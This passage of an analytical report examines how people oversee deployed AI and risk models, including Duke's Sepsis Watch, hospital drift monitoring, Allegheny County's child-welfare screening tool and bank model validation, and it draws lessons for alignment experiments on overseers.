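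The assumption that someone can eventually establish the right answer is harder to defend in radiology. The sandwiching method that Bowman and colleagues used relies on experts or an answer key for that answer. Radiologists are the experts here, but they disagree with one another and sometimes, on bone age, with their own earlier readings. An evaluation that uses their opinions as the answer key can measure a tool's agreement with them, but it cannot show that the tool is better than they are.

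Urbanside's radiologists could easily overrule the software. They did so routinely, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone stopped them, but they lacked the time and evidence to decide when they should. A usage log would not have shown this, because radiologists in all three departments opened the results. A calculation of how many errors escape review would therefore put the review rate near 100%, although radiologists in the breast department often only glanced at the results.

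## Hospitals checking AI after they have bought it

A radiologist can reject a single wrong result but cannot tell from one case whether a tool is getting worse across the hospital. Somebody has to review many cases together, and somebody needs the authority to change or withdraw the tool.

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records, according to the federal government brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025). These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of developing a disease or being readmitted to hospital. Among hospitals that used them, 80% had models from their records software supplier, 52% had models from other outside developers, and 50% had built some of their own.

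### Who approves, tests and stops a tool

In the same survey, three-quarters of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one group responsible for evaluating the models, and a quarter named four. A special committee or task force was responsible at 66% of these hospitals, heads of departments at 60% and IT staff at 41%. The brief covers only responsibility for evaluation, which does not necessarily include the power to switch a model off.

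In *Critical activities for successful implementation and adoption of AI in healthcare*, Nair, Nygren and colleagues (2025) asked people in Sweden, seven experts and 11 people who had worked on four AI projects, what a hospital should do before it adopts a tool. Interviewees recommended checking that the tool has the right regulatory certificate, finding out what data the developer trained it on, and possibly testing it on the hospital's own data. One expert added that the hospital should find out on what terms it can monitor and retrain the model. The researchers took whatever cases they could find, because few Swedish projects had reached routine use. The recommendations therefore show what experienced people consider good practice, which may not be what a typical hospital does.

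Local testing can greatly change how people judge a tool, as it did for the managers at Urbanside. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites a COVID-19 diagnosis tool that had an AUC above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 in use at several hospitals.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

The best-documented case of a hospital introducing such a model began in 2016, when Duke University Hospital in North Carolina started a project to detect sepsis sooner in its emergency department. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early. An earlier alert system had exhausted staff with alarms and had not improved patients' outcomes. The new system, Sepsis Watch, went live on 5 November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine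 Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital built and introduced it.

The model used each patient's medical history, laboratory results, vital signs and medication. Every hour it estimated the chance that the patient would meet Duke's definition of sepsis within the next four hours, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). A separate program checked every five minutes for patients who already met the definition. On an average day about 14 patients met it and about seven were at high risk.

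Duke sent the alerts to a nurse on the rapid response team, which cares for patients throughout the hospital. The nurse carried a tablet and phoned an emergency doctor about every patient who had sepsis or a high risk of it. If the doctor confirmed that the patient needed treatment, the nurse moved the patient to a treatment list and followed up on the tests and antibiotics due within three and six hours.

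For three months before the launch, the team ran the system on live data without using it to guide care. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases three days after the event to check the alert threshold. The team also wanted no more than four high-risk alerts an hour, because one nurse had to handle them all. The number of patients who were reviewed therefore depended partly on how many calls a nurse could make.

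### The work behind the phone calls

Contacting the doctor was a single step on Duke's workflow diagram, but in practice it took diplomacy. Rapid response nurses, who had previously had little to do with emergency doctors, were now phoning them about patients in the doctors' own department. Some doctors reacted with indifference or suspicion, according to the press report *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. When they asked why the system had flagged a patient, nurse Dina Sarro said, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

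In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins studied how the hospital adapted to the system. They use "repair" to mean mending the working relationships and routines that a new technology disrupts, and they found that nurses did most of this work. Nurses worked around the professional hierarchy and thought carefully about how to present a risk score to a doctor. They also used their knowledge of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*.

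Elish and Watkins argue that people in AI give credit for inventing a system and overlook the daily work that makes it function. Duke's leaders probably added to the problem by accepting a model that was hard to interpret in exchange for better performance. They reasoned that the treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever its cause. That made sense for a doctor who had already decided to treat, but it was less helpful to a nurse trying to persuade a doctor that the patient needed treatment.

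Nurses at Duke helped design the application, and in the last four weeks before launch the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the groups involved. At first the rapid response nurse reported overdue treatments to a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. This turned out to be the wrong person to call, so the team changed the process to have the rapid response nurse call the patient's bedside nurse directly. The project took about 8,000 staff hours, not counting the time of the many students and trainees who worked on it.

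### What Duke could and could not see

A committee of doctors, nurses and administrators oversaw Sepsis Watch. The committee's four goals were to promote the application, train staff, report on patient numbers and treatment, and plan for the period after the pilot. It approved every proposed change, but its goals did not include deciding when to switch the system off.

The weekly reports covered how many patients were on the lists, how long they stayed there and whether they received treatment on time. None of these measures showed how often a high-risk score was correct. A separate page tracked the model's average inputs and outputs, which could reveal a broken data feed or a change in the patients, but not a wrong prediction.

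Measuring accuracy after launch is hard because the alerts change what happens to patients. In an invented example, the model gives 100 patients a high score, and 60 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. If treatment prevents 20 of those cases, the records will show sepsis in only 40 patients. The model's accuracy on these patients will seem to have dropped from 60% to 40%, although only the treatment has changed. Retraining the model on these records would treat the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented as if they had never been in danger. Sendak and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left it to later research.

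They also reported no results for patients, which later writers have sometimes missed. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment and cites the 62% of patients who received antibiotics within three hours, but that figure comes from March to August 2018, before the system was in use. The review also describes a later test of the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health. That test can show whether the scores predict sepsis there, but not whether nurses there could get doctors to act on them.

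Some evidence suggests that a sepsis model can help when nurses relay its alerts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) evaluated a different system and found lower mortality after its introduction. Nurses decided which alerts to pass on to doctors, and passed on about 55%. Patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to get antibiotics in time, which may partly explain the fall in deaths. But nurses may have passed on the alerts for patients who looked sickest, and doctors might have treated those patients promptly anyway.

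### Why decline goes unnoticed

A new scanner or a revised treatment guideline can make a model less accurate. Hospital staff call this kind of distributional shift "drift". For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people about how hospitals deal with it. Ten were clinical informaticists, who specialise in medical data and software. The others were clinicians, computer scientists and experts in law or ethics.

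Nearly all the interviewees knew about drift, but none described a well-resourced system for catching it. One informatics chief recalled that five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each model once a year. Another interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. An AI model that depended on the laboratory's data would have received the same wrong results, although the failure itself was not an AI failure.

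Interviewees disagreed about whose job monitoring should be. A computer scientist thought machine-learning researchers lacked the expertise and hospital IT teams were already overwhelmed. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to sending every player off a football pitch except the goalkeeper. Nurses might each notice one odd result without anyone connecting the results. Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum, in which many people take part in introducing a model but nobody is responsible for maintaining it.

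They also suggest that hospitals benefit from not knowing, because a hospital may escape liability for harm it never discovered. The interviews support this less well. Participants described institutions that rushed ahead for fear of being "left behind", but all the participants did some academic research, and few were in a position to know hospital executives' reasons for their decisions. Overworked staff and unclear job descriptions could cause the same neglect without anyone intending it.

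Interview studies elsewhere also found responsibility hard to assign. Radiologists in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) mostly wanted vendors and hospitals to share the monitoring, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Clinicians in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) did not know whether the doctor, hospital, developer or regulator would be held responsible for harm to a patient.

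One informaticist in the study by Owens and colleagues proposed copying the US rules for hospital laboratories. A laboratory must check an approved test locally before using it, and must appoint a director who is responsible for its quality. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, supports the general idea, finding that monitoring was more useful when it came with a named owner, a route for raising problems and a way to correct them.

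Some hospitals have barely reached the stage of checking AI they have bought. Leenen, Hiemstra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complex nature of implementation of Artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, interviewed 13 doctors, researchers and governance staff at a 942-bed Dutch teaching hospital. Many of the hospital's projects had produced a working prototype with no plan for using it. Even validation was a burden, as one doctor estimated that each image took three to four minutes to check, so a set of 4,000 would take between 200 and 267 hours.

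Another doctor there wanted AI to check his judgment when he was called in the middle of the night and was less alert. Alignment researchers usually picture a person catching the AI's mistakes, but this doctor would be poorly placed to do that at such an hour.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

Conteh and colleagues report that "only 58.1%" of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. The figure comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. Chang and colleagues analysed the same survey and show that the figure is the share of hospitals using predictive AI that monitored *all or most* of their models. Another 20% monitored some or a few, so 79% monitored at least a few, after rounding. A further 18%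 did not know, so only about 3% seem to have said they monitored none.

Conteh and colleagues add that most of the hospitals that monitored lacked continuous drift detection. Huang and colleagues' article gives no figure for that.

The corrected number is more reassuring, but it provides little evidence of how well hospitals monitor their models. A hospital that briefly checks each model once a year could truthfully answer yes, as could one that tracks errors every week. Hospitals also reported on themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and only 51% of those invited in 2024 responded. Both teams weighted the answers to adjust for hospitals that did not respond, but weighting cannot correct for differences they did not measure. For example, hospitals that neglect their models may be less willing to fill in a survey about them.

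The survey and the interviews are therefore compatible. Most hospitals using predictive AI do some monitoring, but that monitoring can still be as haphazard as Owens and colleagues' interviewees described. The 18% of respondents who did not know fit the interviews especially well, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

In 2023, hospitals were more likely to test models on their own patients if they had built some models themselves, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger group, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Small hospitals that buy their models may have the least money for local testing, even though they may need it most because their patients may differ from the developer's.

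### Notes and messages written by AI

Hospitals also use language models to write notes from recorded consultations, draft replies to patients and summarise records. The main safeguard is a clinician who reads the draft and corrects it.

A doctor can check an AI-written note against a conversation that has just ended. A summary of a long medical history is harder to check, because the doctor has to go through the whole history to find omissions. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that emergency doctors at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, spend an average of 20 minutes per patient going through such information.

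Griot and colleagues built an assistant into that hospital's records system. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors held 482 conversations with it, mostly to summarise records, find information or draft notes. The assistant was then made available across the hospital, and 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations over five months. For each question, it retrieved up to 20 internal documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters, and up to ten recent ones from other providers. A summary could therefore accurately reflect everything the model received and still miss something important in an older file.

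Users sent less feedback once the assistant was part of their routine. This could mean that the tool was reliable or that users were checking it less carefully, and the same is true of the finding that radiologists rejected fewer of the embolism tool's flags over time. Griot and colleagues concluded that a hospital cannot depend on voluntary reports and needs automated monitoring too. The study did not measure the accuracy of the assistant's answers in use, the time saved or the effect on patients.

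Earlier studies reviewed by Griot and colleagues had mixed results on whether AI tools save work. AI-drafted messages often needed heavy editing, particularly when they contained bad news, and one trial of drafted replies to patients found no measurable reduction in workload. Tools that write notes from recorded visits have done better. The US health provider Kaiser Permanente gave one to over 7,000 doctors and estimated that it saved about a minute of record-keeping per visit. But as of late 2025, Griot and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how these tools affected error rates or patients' health.

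Some uses of AI reduce the clinician's role further. Scientific American reports that a pilot in Utah uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions, and that physician associations have opposed the removal of human oversight.

### A licensing exam compared with a clinic

Developers often cite high scores on medical licensing exams as early evidence that a language model is ready for clinical work. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) compares such an exam with a clinician's use of a model to choose tests and reach a diagnosis.

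| | Licensing exam | Clinical use | Does the assumption hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Licensing boards with clinical expertise | Clinicians dealing with real patients | Partly |
| Information | Complete from the start | Incomplete, and gathered along the way | No |
| Form of the exchange | One question and one answer | Several rounds | No |
| Final decision | The model's answer | The doctor's choice of tests and diagnosis | No |
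| Measure of success | Correct exam answers | Correct diagnoses and interpretation of tests for actual patients | No |

Raman and colleagues call the first three rows task assumptions. Developers can make a test more realistic on these points by collecting real conversations. The last two rows are outcome assumptions. They depend on what people do with the answers, so researchers have to observe people using the model.

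In one cited study, performance dropped by up to 15% when researchers replaced exam questions with cases from real hospital records. No doctor made the final decision in that comparison, so it did not test the assumptions about outcomes.

Raman and colleagues used a randomised trial with members of the public to estimate the effect of both kinds of assumption. The models identified the medical condition 95% of the time when given a complete description written by doctors, 83% when a layperson gave the description in a single message, and 64% when the information came out over a conversation. People who had to name the condition themselves after talking to the model were right 34% of the time, no better than people without its help. Of the 61 percentage points lost, 31 came from the task assumptions, and Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 to outcome assumptions.

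The split is rough because the 30 points are what remained after the other two steps, so they include anything the researchers failed to model. Clinicians might also lose less than laypeople, because they know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a bad answer. But the problem remains with professional users. In another trial that Raman and colleagues discuss, health workers rated notes written with a language model's help more favourably and reconsidered their decisions, but became no better at choosing which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

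Even when a tool scores well before release, a hospital therefore cannot be sure how accurate it will be on its own patients or whether staff will make better decisions with it. A silent trial like Duke's can help the hospital assess accuracy, because the model runs on live data before anyone has changed a patient's treatment in response. It cannot show how staff will react, because nobody is acting on the scores. Duke could learn how emergency doctors would respond to nurses' calls about the algorithm's warnings only after the nurses had started making those calls.

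## Child-welfare screeners overriding a risk score

Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored the families that callers report to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The score and the staff's decision address different questions, whereas a radiologist and a diagnostic tool address the same question, even when experts disagree about the answer. Staff often override the score, and these overrides are unusually well documented because the county has opened its records and offices to outside researchers.

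### What the tool predicts and who decides

State law requires Allegheny County to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. Most reports allege neglect or a risk of harm instead, and the county can choose which of these to investigate. A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family in county databases and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the home, or "screen out", which closes it. A supervisor makes the final decision. The county's Department of Human Services reports more than 80 decisions a day (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

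For each child in the household, the tool estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that the tool uses records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports and contacts with courts and jails. Race is not an input. The tool converts the probabilities to scores from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

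At both ends of the scale, a default decision replaces the number. These were the rules in 2024:

| Score and ages | What the screener sees | Default | Deciding otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate | A supervisor must approve |
| 1–12, with all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Close the report | No special approval |
| All others | The score | None | – |

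A high-risk label makes investigation the default, but staff can override it. They followed this default in 61% of cases from December 2016 to November 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so they cannot defer to it.

The tool appears to be still in use. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe its third version, which dates from July 2019, as the latest.

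### When the tool showed the wrong score

After the launch, a software fault fed the model zeros in place of some of its inputs. Staff saw scores that were too low or too high, though usually only slightly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data ran to December 2017 and covered 11,802 reports that staff were free to screen in or out.

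Staff paid attention to the tool. Among reports with a correct score high enough to trigger the default to investigate, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the launch. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The screeners compensated for some of the wrong scores. Among reports displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly displayed the default to investigate, they still investigated 57% of the reports, compared with 66% of all reports that carried the default.

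This is strong evidence that staff did not comply blindly, but weaker evidence that they recognised particular errors. A screener who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, because the phone call and the correct score both reflect the family's real situation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, so staff seem to have avoided many bad decisions without realising that the software was broken.

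It probably helped that staff could still look up the correct information in the county's databases and had learned to judge reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool is in place would do as well. When other researchers visited the office a few years later, four of the nine screeners they met had never done the job without the tool.

### What screeners know and the model lacks

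The researchers, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, reported the study in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Over two visits, they spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing the nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched supervisors make 14 decisions. These numbers are small, but the researchers could ask for reasons on the spot.

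Staff said they decided mainly on the details of the allegation. In one case, the score seemed high because the model had counted a father's records, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying things about a visiting relative, and the model had no data on the visit. Screeners also discounted repeated reports by parents fighting over custody, since each report can raise the score. The model includes the allegation only as a broad category such as "neglect".

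The county told staff little about what went into the model because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work out the inputs themselves by making a game of guessing scores, discussing the odd ones, and running the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. Many of their conclusions were right, for example that repeated reports raise the score. But some staff wrongly thought that every extra person raised the score, although extra children lower it. One supervisor believed that receiving public assistance still counted against a family, although the model had stopped using welfare records in November 2018. Even a worker who knows the family well is making a mistake if they discount a score because of an input the model no longer uses.

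*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports similar reasoning in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle, as Allegheny's staff generally did. When the caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decisions to match the score.

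Wildeman describes caseworkers as rationalising these disagreements, which casts some doubt on the explanation Allegheny's staff give. Every model lacks some context, so a worker can dismiss any unwelcome score by saying so. The objection is much more convincing when the worker can name the missing fact, as the screener could with the jailed father.

### Pressure to agree

An analytics team holds monthly meetings about how often staff override the high-risk default. "Someone's watching," one supervisor said. Staff did not know of any official limit on overrides, but several believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgment.

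An override also requires a written explanation. The tool's designers wanted this to make staff reflect and to collect comments on bad scores. Staff found it tedious, and some stopped commenting because the replies mostly explained why the score was right. Investigators complained to supervisors about being sent to homes for no good reason, and the supervisors found it hard to explain their decisions because investigators do not see the score.

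Staff may also underestimate the tool's influence. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendations, then changed one from "screen out" to "screen in" while a researcher watched. The score was high, but not high enough to trigger the default.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight because staff who rarely override the tool may agree with it, or they may be avoiding paperwork and trouble with management.

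### Present danger and later removal

Even with perfect information and no pressure, staff and the model could disagree because they are judging different things. Staff mostly ask whether the child is safe now. The model predicts whether a court will remove the child in the next two years. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff screen out 100 reports with high scores, and that someone later establishes what the situation was at the time of the call:

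| | Court removes the child within two years | No removal |
|---|---|---|
| Child was safe at the time of the call | 15 | 75 |
| Child was in danger at the time of the call | 5 | 5 |

Staff made 20 mistakes measured by the model's target and 10 measured by their own. Only five reports are mistakes on both measures, and 20 are mistakes on just one.

The county chose the distant target to make staff consider long-term risks that they tended to neglect. A child who is safe today but will be in foster care in 18 months might benefit from help now, so a screener who considers only present danger does only part of what the county wants. Some staff accepted this in principle but told Kawakami and colleagues that they did not know how to combine the two kinds of risk. Others rejected any use of long-term predictions in screening.

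Removal is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it depends on what the county does. One screener thought the county's involvement was bound to increase the risk of removal "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". An investigation may also lead to help that makes the home safe, and a test based on removals would then count the investigation as unnecessary because no removal followed.

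Rittenhouse and colleagues' results depend on the definition of an unnecessary investigation. Among the highest-risk families, investigations not followed by a child entering foster care within six months became more common after the tool arrived, but investigations that confirmed none of the allegations became less common.

### Does discretion reduce racial gaps?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone. After the county supplied better data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations for 35,697 children reported between August 2016 and May 2018. The comparison assumes that, with the tool deciding alone, every child it rated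 as high-risk would have been investigated.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was much smaller when staff used the tool than it would have been with the tool alone. The comparison is imperfect because relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%. But the tool's gap is still larger than the staff's if only children whose scores triggered the default are investigated. That rule would lead to investigations of 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

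GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of the research, quotes a worker from the interviews who considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant to a family's present situation. Staff may have narrowed the racial gap by discounting such old records, whether or not they were thinking about race.

A smaller gap does not prove the decisions were better. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the tool or staff were more accurate, even at predicting the outcome the tool was built to predict.

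Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never intended the tool to act alone. They compared staff decisions before and after its introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than reports involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-risk reports, it reduced the gap by 6 points, or about 65%.

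Staff also missed fewer serious cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a case as missed if staff screened out the report and a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of reports involving Black children, about three fewer per 1,000 reports in each group. The improvement came from the highest-risk reports, which the default makes harder to screen out. This is the best evidence from Allegheny that unrestricted discretion had been adding error and bias.

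The evidence has weaknesses. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool. Other changes in the same years could have affected the gap, although the researchers found no consistent earlier trend. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the improvement among the highest-risk reports lasted. Stapleton and colleagues' figures show a drop of only 0.7 points, but the figures start in 2015 and count children instead of reports.

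The two findings are compatible. Staff using the tool probably produced a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have, and they also seem to have produced a smaller gap than staff without it. Staff discounted information that did not bear on the child's safety, while the default made it harder for them to dismiss a high-risk referral without investigation. A study that makes only one of these comparisons will favor staff discretion if its baseline is the tool alone, or the tool if its baseline is the decisions staff made before they had it.

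An experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, avoids some of the problems of before-and-after comparisons by randomly varying whether staff could see a risk score. According to *Better Together?* (2025), access to the score reduced racial gaps in the investigation of low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that fewer children went to hospital with injuries, possibly because the score freed staff to focus on other aspects of the allegation. Black children made up only 4% of the children in that system, so the racial result is based on a small group.

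### Can a right to override excuse a bad tool?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, objects to relying on human discretion as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. As a result, the policies can legitimise flawed tools. An agency can point to the person who has the final say instead of showing that the tool works, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify a tool and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then obtain public approval before adopting it.

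The Allegheny case supports part of this argument. The county emphasises that staff always keep their discretion, but it withholds the model's inputs and tracks overrides, both of which make discretion harder to use well. But De-Arteaga and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that people cannot correct a tool, at least for this office in its first 17 months with the system.

The county has not relied on discretion alone, either. The Allegheny County DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists outside evaluations of how staff adopted the tool and of its effects. Green's criticism would apply more strongly to an agency that copied the override procedure but skipped the evaluations.

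### Scoring the person who oversees

Alignment experiments usually score an overseer against one set of correct answers. In Allegheny, even a complete and accurate record of court removals would not show whether staff were right to override the tool, because staff were judging something other than whether a court would remove a child. A test scored on removals would penalise a screener who correctly judged a child safe if a court removed that child a year later for a new reason.

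Many experiments also give the AI all the information the person has, and often more. Kawakami and colleagues warn that this can make the AI look better than it would in a workplace like the hotline, where the person and the AI each have information the other lacks. The off-switch game is closer to the hotline in this respect, because only the human knows what the robot's action is worth. But the game has only one human and one value, while in Allegheny the screener, the supervisor and the county can each value the same investigation differently.

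In a fairer test, researchers would tell overseers which outcome they are responsible for and record their reasons before anyone knows what happened. Researchers would also report present danger, later removal and injuries separately, so that readers could see where the measures conflict. Injuries treated in hospital are especially useful because they are neither the model's target nor a decision by the child-welfare agency.

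Researchers can also reproduce the software fault in a simulation, showing some overseers a wrong score and others the correct one for the same case. The difference between their decisions shows how much a wrong score affects them, and researchers don't have to agree on the right decision first. But this method tests only for errors in calculating the score. It would identify a screener who always followed the displayed score, but miss one who ignored it and rebuilt the model's prediction from the same records. That screener might still send an investigator because of the father in jail.

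## Bank risk officers validating models they did not build

Owens and colleagues described hospitals where nobody was responsible for a model after its introduction. Large banks give that responsibility to validators, who test models built by colleagues elsewhere in the bank and can demand changes before anyone uses a model to grant loans or stop card payments. Banks have done this for years under the name model risk management, and it resembles the independent evaluation that alignment researchers want for AI.

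Model validation developed around models that a bank could inspect in detail. Banks now also rent general-purpose language models from suppliers, who don't share the training data and can change the models at any time.

### The inventory and the three lines of defence

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) are the three federal agencies that supervise US banks. Their current joint guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Model risk is the financial harm that can follow when people act on those estimates. Even an accurate model is risky if staff use it for the wrong purpose.

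Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing. They decide how closely to examine each one based on its purpose and how much of the business depends on it.

The agencies call the central activity "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective about it, and have enough standing in the bank to make others act on what they find.

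Banks divide the work of checking models among three lines of defence, as Ahmadi Achachlouei explains in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026). Developers test their own model, validators outside the development team test it again, and internal auditors check whether the validators do their job properly.

### A credit model on its way to approval

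Ahmadi Achachlouei built an artificial credit scorecard with planted faults to work out how banks should grade AI assistants that help validators. No AI assistant has been tested on it yet, but it is a good small example of what validators look for.

The program estimates the chance that a borrower will default from one number, the share of the credit limit already in use. It sorts borrowers into three bands, divided at 30% and 80%, and gives each band a score. The odds of repayment double with every extra 20 points. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 550, which corresponds to a default risk of about 10%.

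The business first states what the model is for, and the bank then gives the model a risk rating. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues base the rating on how much the business relies on the output, how serious an error would be, how complex the model is and whether the bank can run the necessary controls. They work at Wells Fargo but write in their own names.

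The developers then test the scorecard and hand it over with their documents. Validators assess whether the design makes sense (conceptual soundness), compare predictions with what borrowers did (outcomes analysis), and review the plan for monitoring the model in use. They also check that the program matches its specification, which in the example they do with 40 prepared inputs.

One version of the scorecard has the wrong weight in the top band. A borrower using 90% of the limit should score 536 and be turned down, but the program gives 561 and approves the loan, because it puts the default risk at about 7% instead of 16%. Ten of the 40 inputs expose the fault. Another version puts a borrower using exactly 80% of the limit in the wrong band, which adds 11.5 points. The bank would still refuse the loan, so a validator who compared only the decisions would miss the error.

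A third version passes all the prepared tests. In a note, the developer describes its predictions as acceptable, but in one group of customers, 45 people defaulted where the model had predicted 20. To catch this, a validator has to doubt the note and check the records.

If the validators approve the scorecard, staff confirm that the installed version behaves like the tested one and keep comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. When a bank urgently needs a model, the agencies accept that it may use one before validation is complete, with tighter limits or closer monitoring.

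### The same steps for a rented language model

Suppose the bank now wants to use a rented language model to read loan applications and draft recommendations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues worked through how to validate models of this kind, and most of the usual steps need a substitute.

| Step | The bank's own scorecard | A rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | One model with one purpose | One model with many possible uses, some of them unapproved |
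| Conceptual soundness | Validators examine the design, data and code | Validators read published research on the model and examine the bank's own prompts and settings |
| Repeating a result | The same input gives the same score | The text can vary from run to run |
| Outcomes analysis | Validators compare predicted and actual defaults | People grade samples of text for accuracy, relevance and tone |
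| Changes to the model | The bank chooses when | The supplier may choose when |

Validators cannot inspect the training data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of data on that scale, and suppliers share few details of how they built the model. Validators review the research literature instead, which is a weak substitute because much of the public information about a commercial model comes from the company selling it.

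Grading the output is possible but slow. A summary of a company's accounts can get the trend right and the figures wrong, so the grader has to check the summary against the accounts, whereas the scorecard's validators only had to wait and count defaults.

Changes to the model cause a different problem, because a bank may have to justify a decision months later. In an experiment with credit data that Han (2026) describes in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, but that was enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor with only the new model cannot reproduce the original refusal, and the new model's explanation does not account for it.

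A bank can keep a copy of the old version of a model it owns. If it rents the model, it can ask the supplier to hold the version fixed, but Han argues that this does not preserve everything that shaped the decision, such as the supplier's own instructions to the model or the information its tools returned that day. A repeatable answer is also not enough, because Han found that a credit system can give perfectly consistent decisions after it has lost the ability to tell applicants apart.

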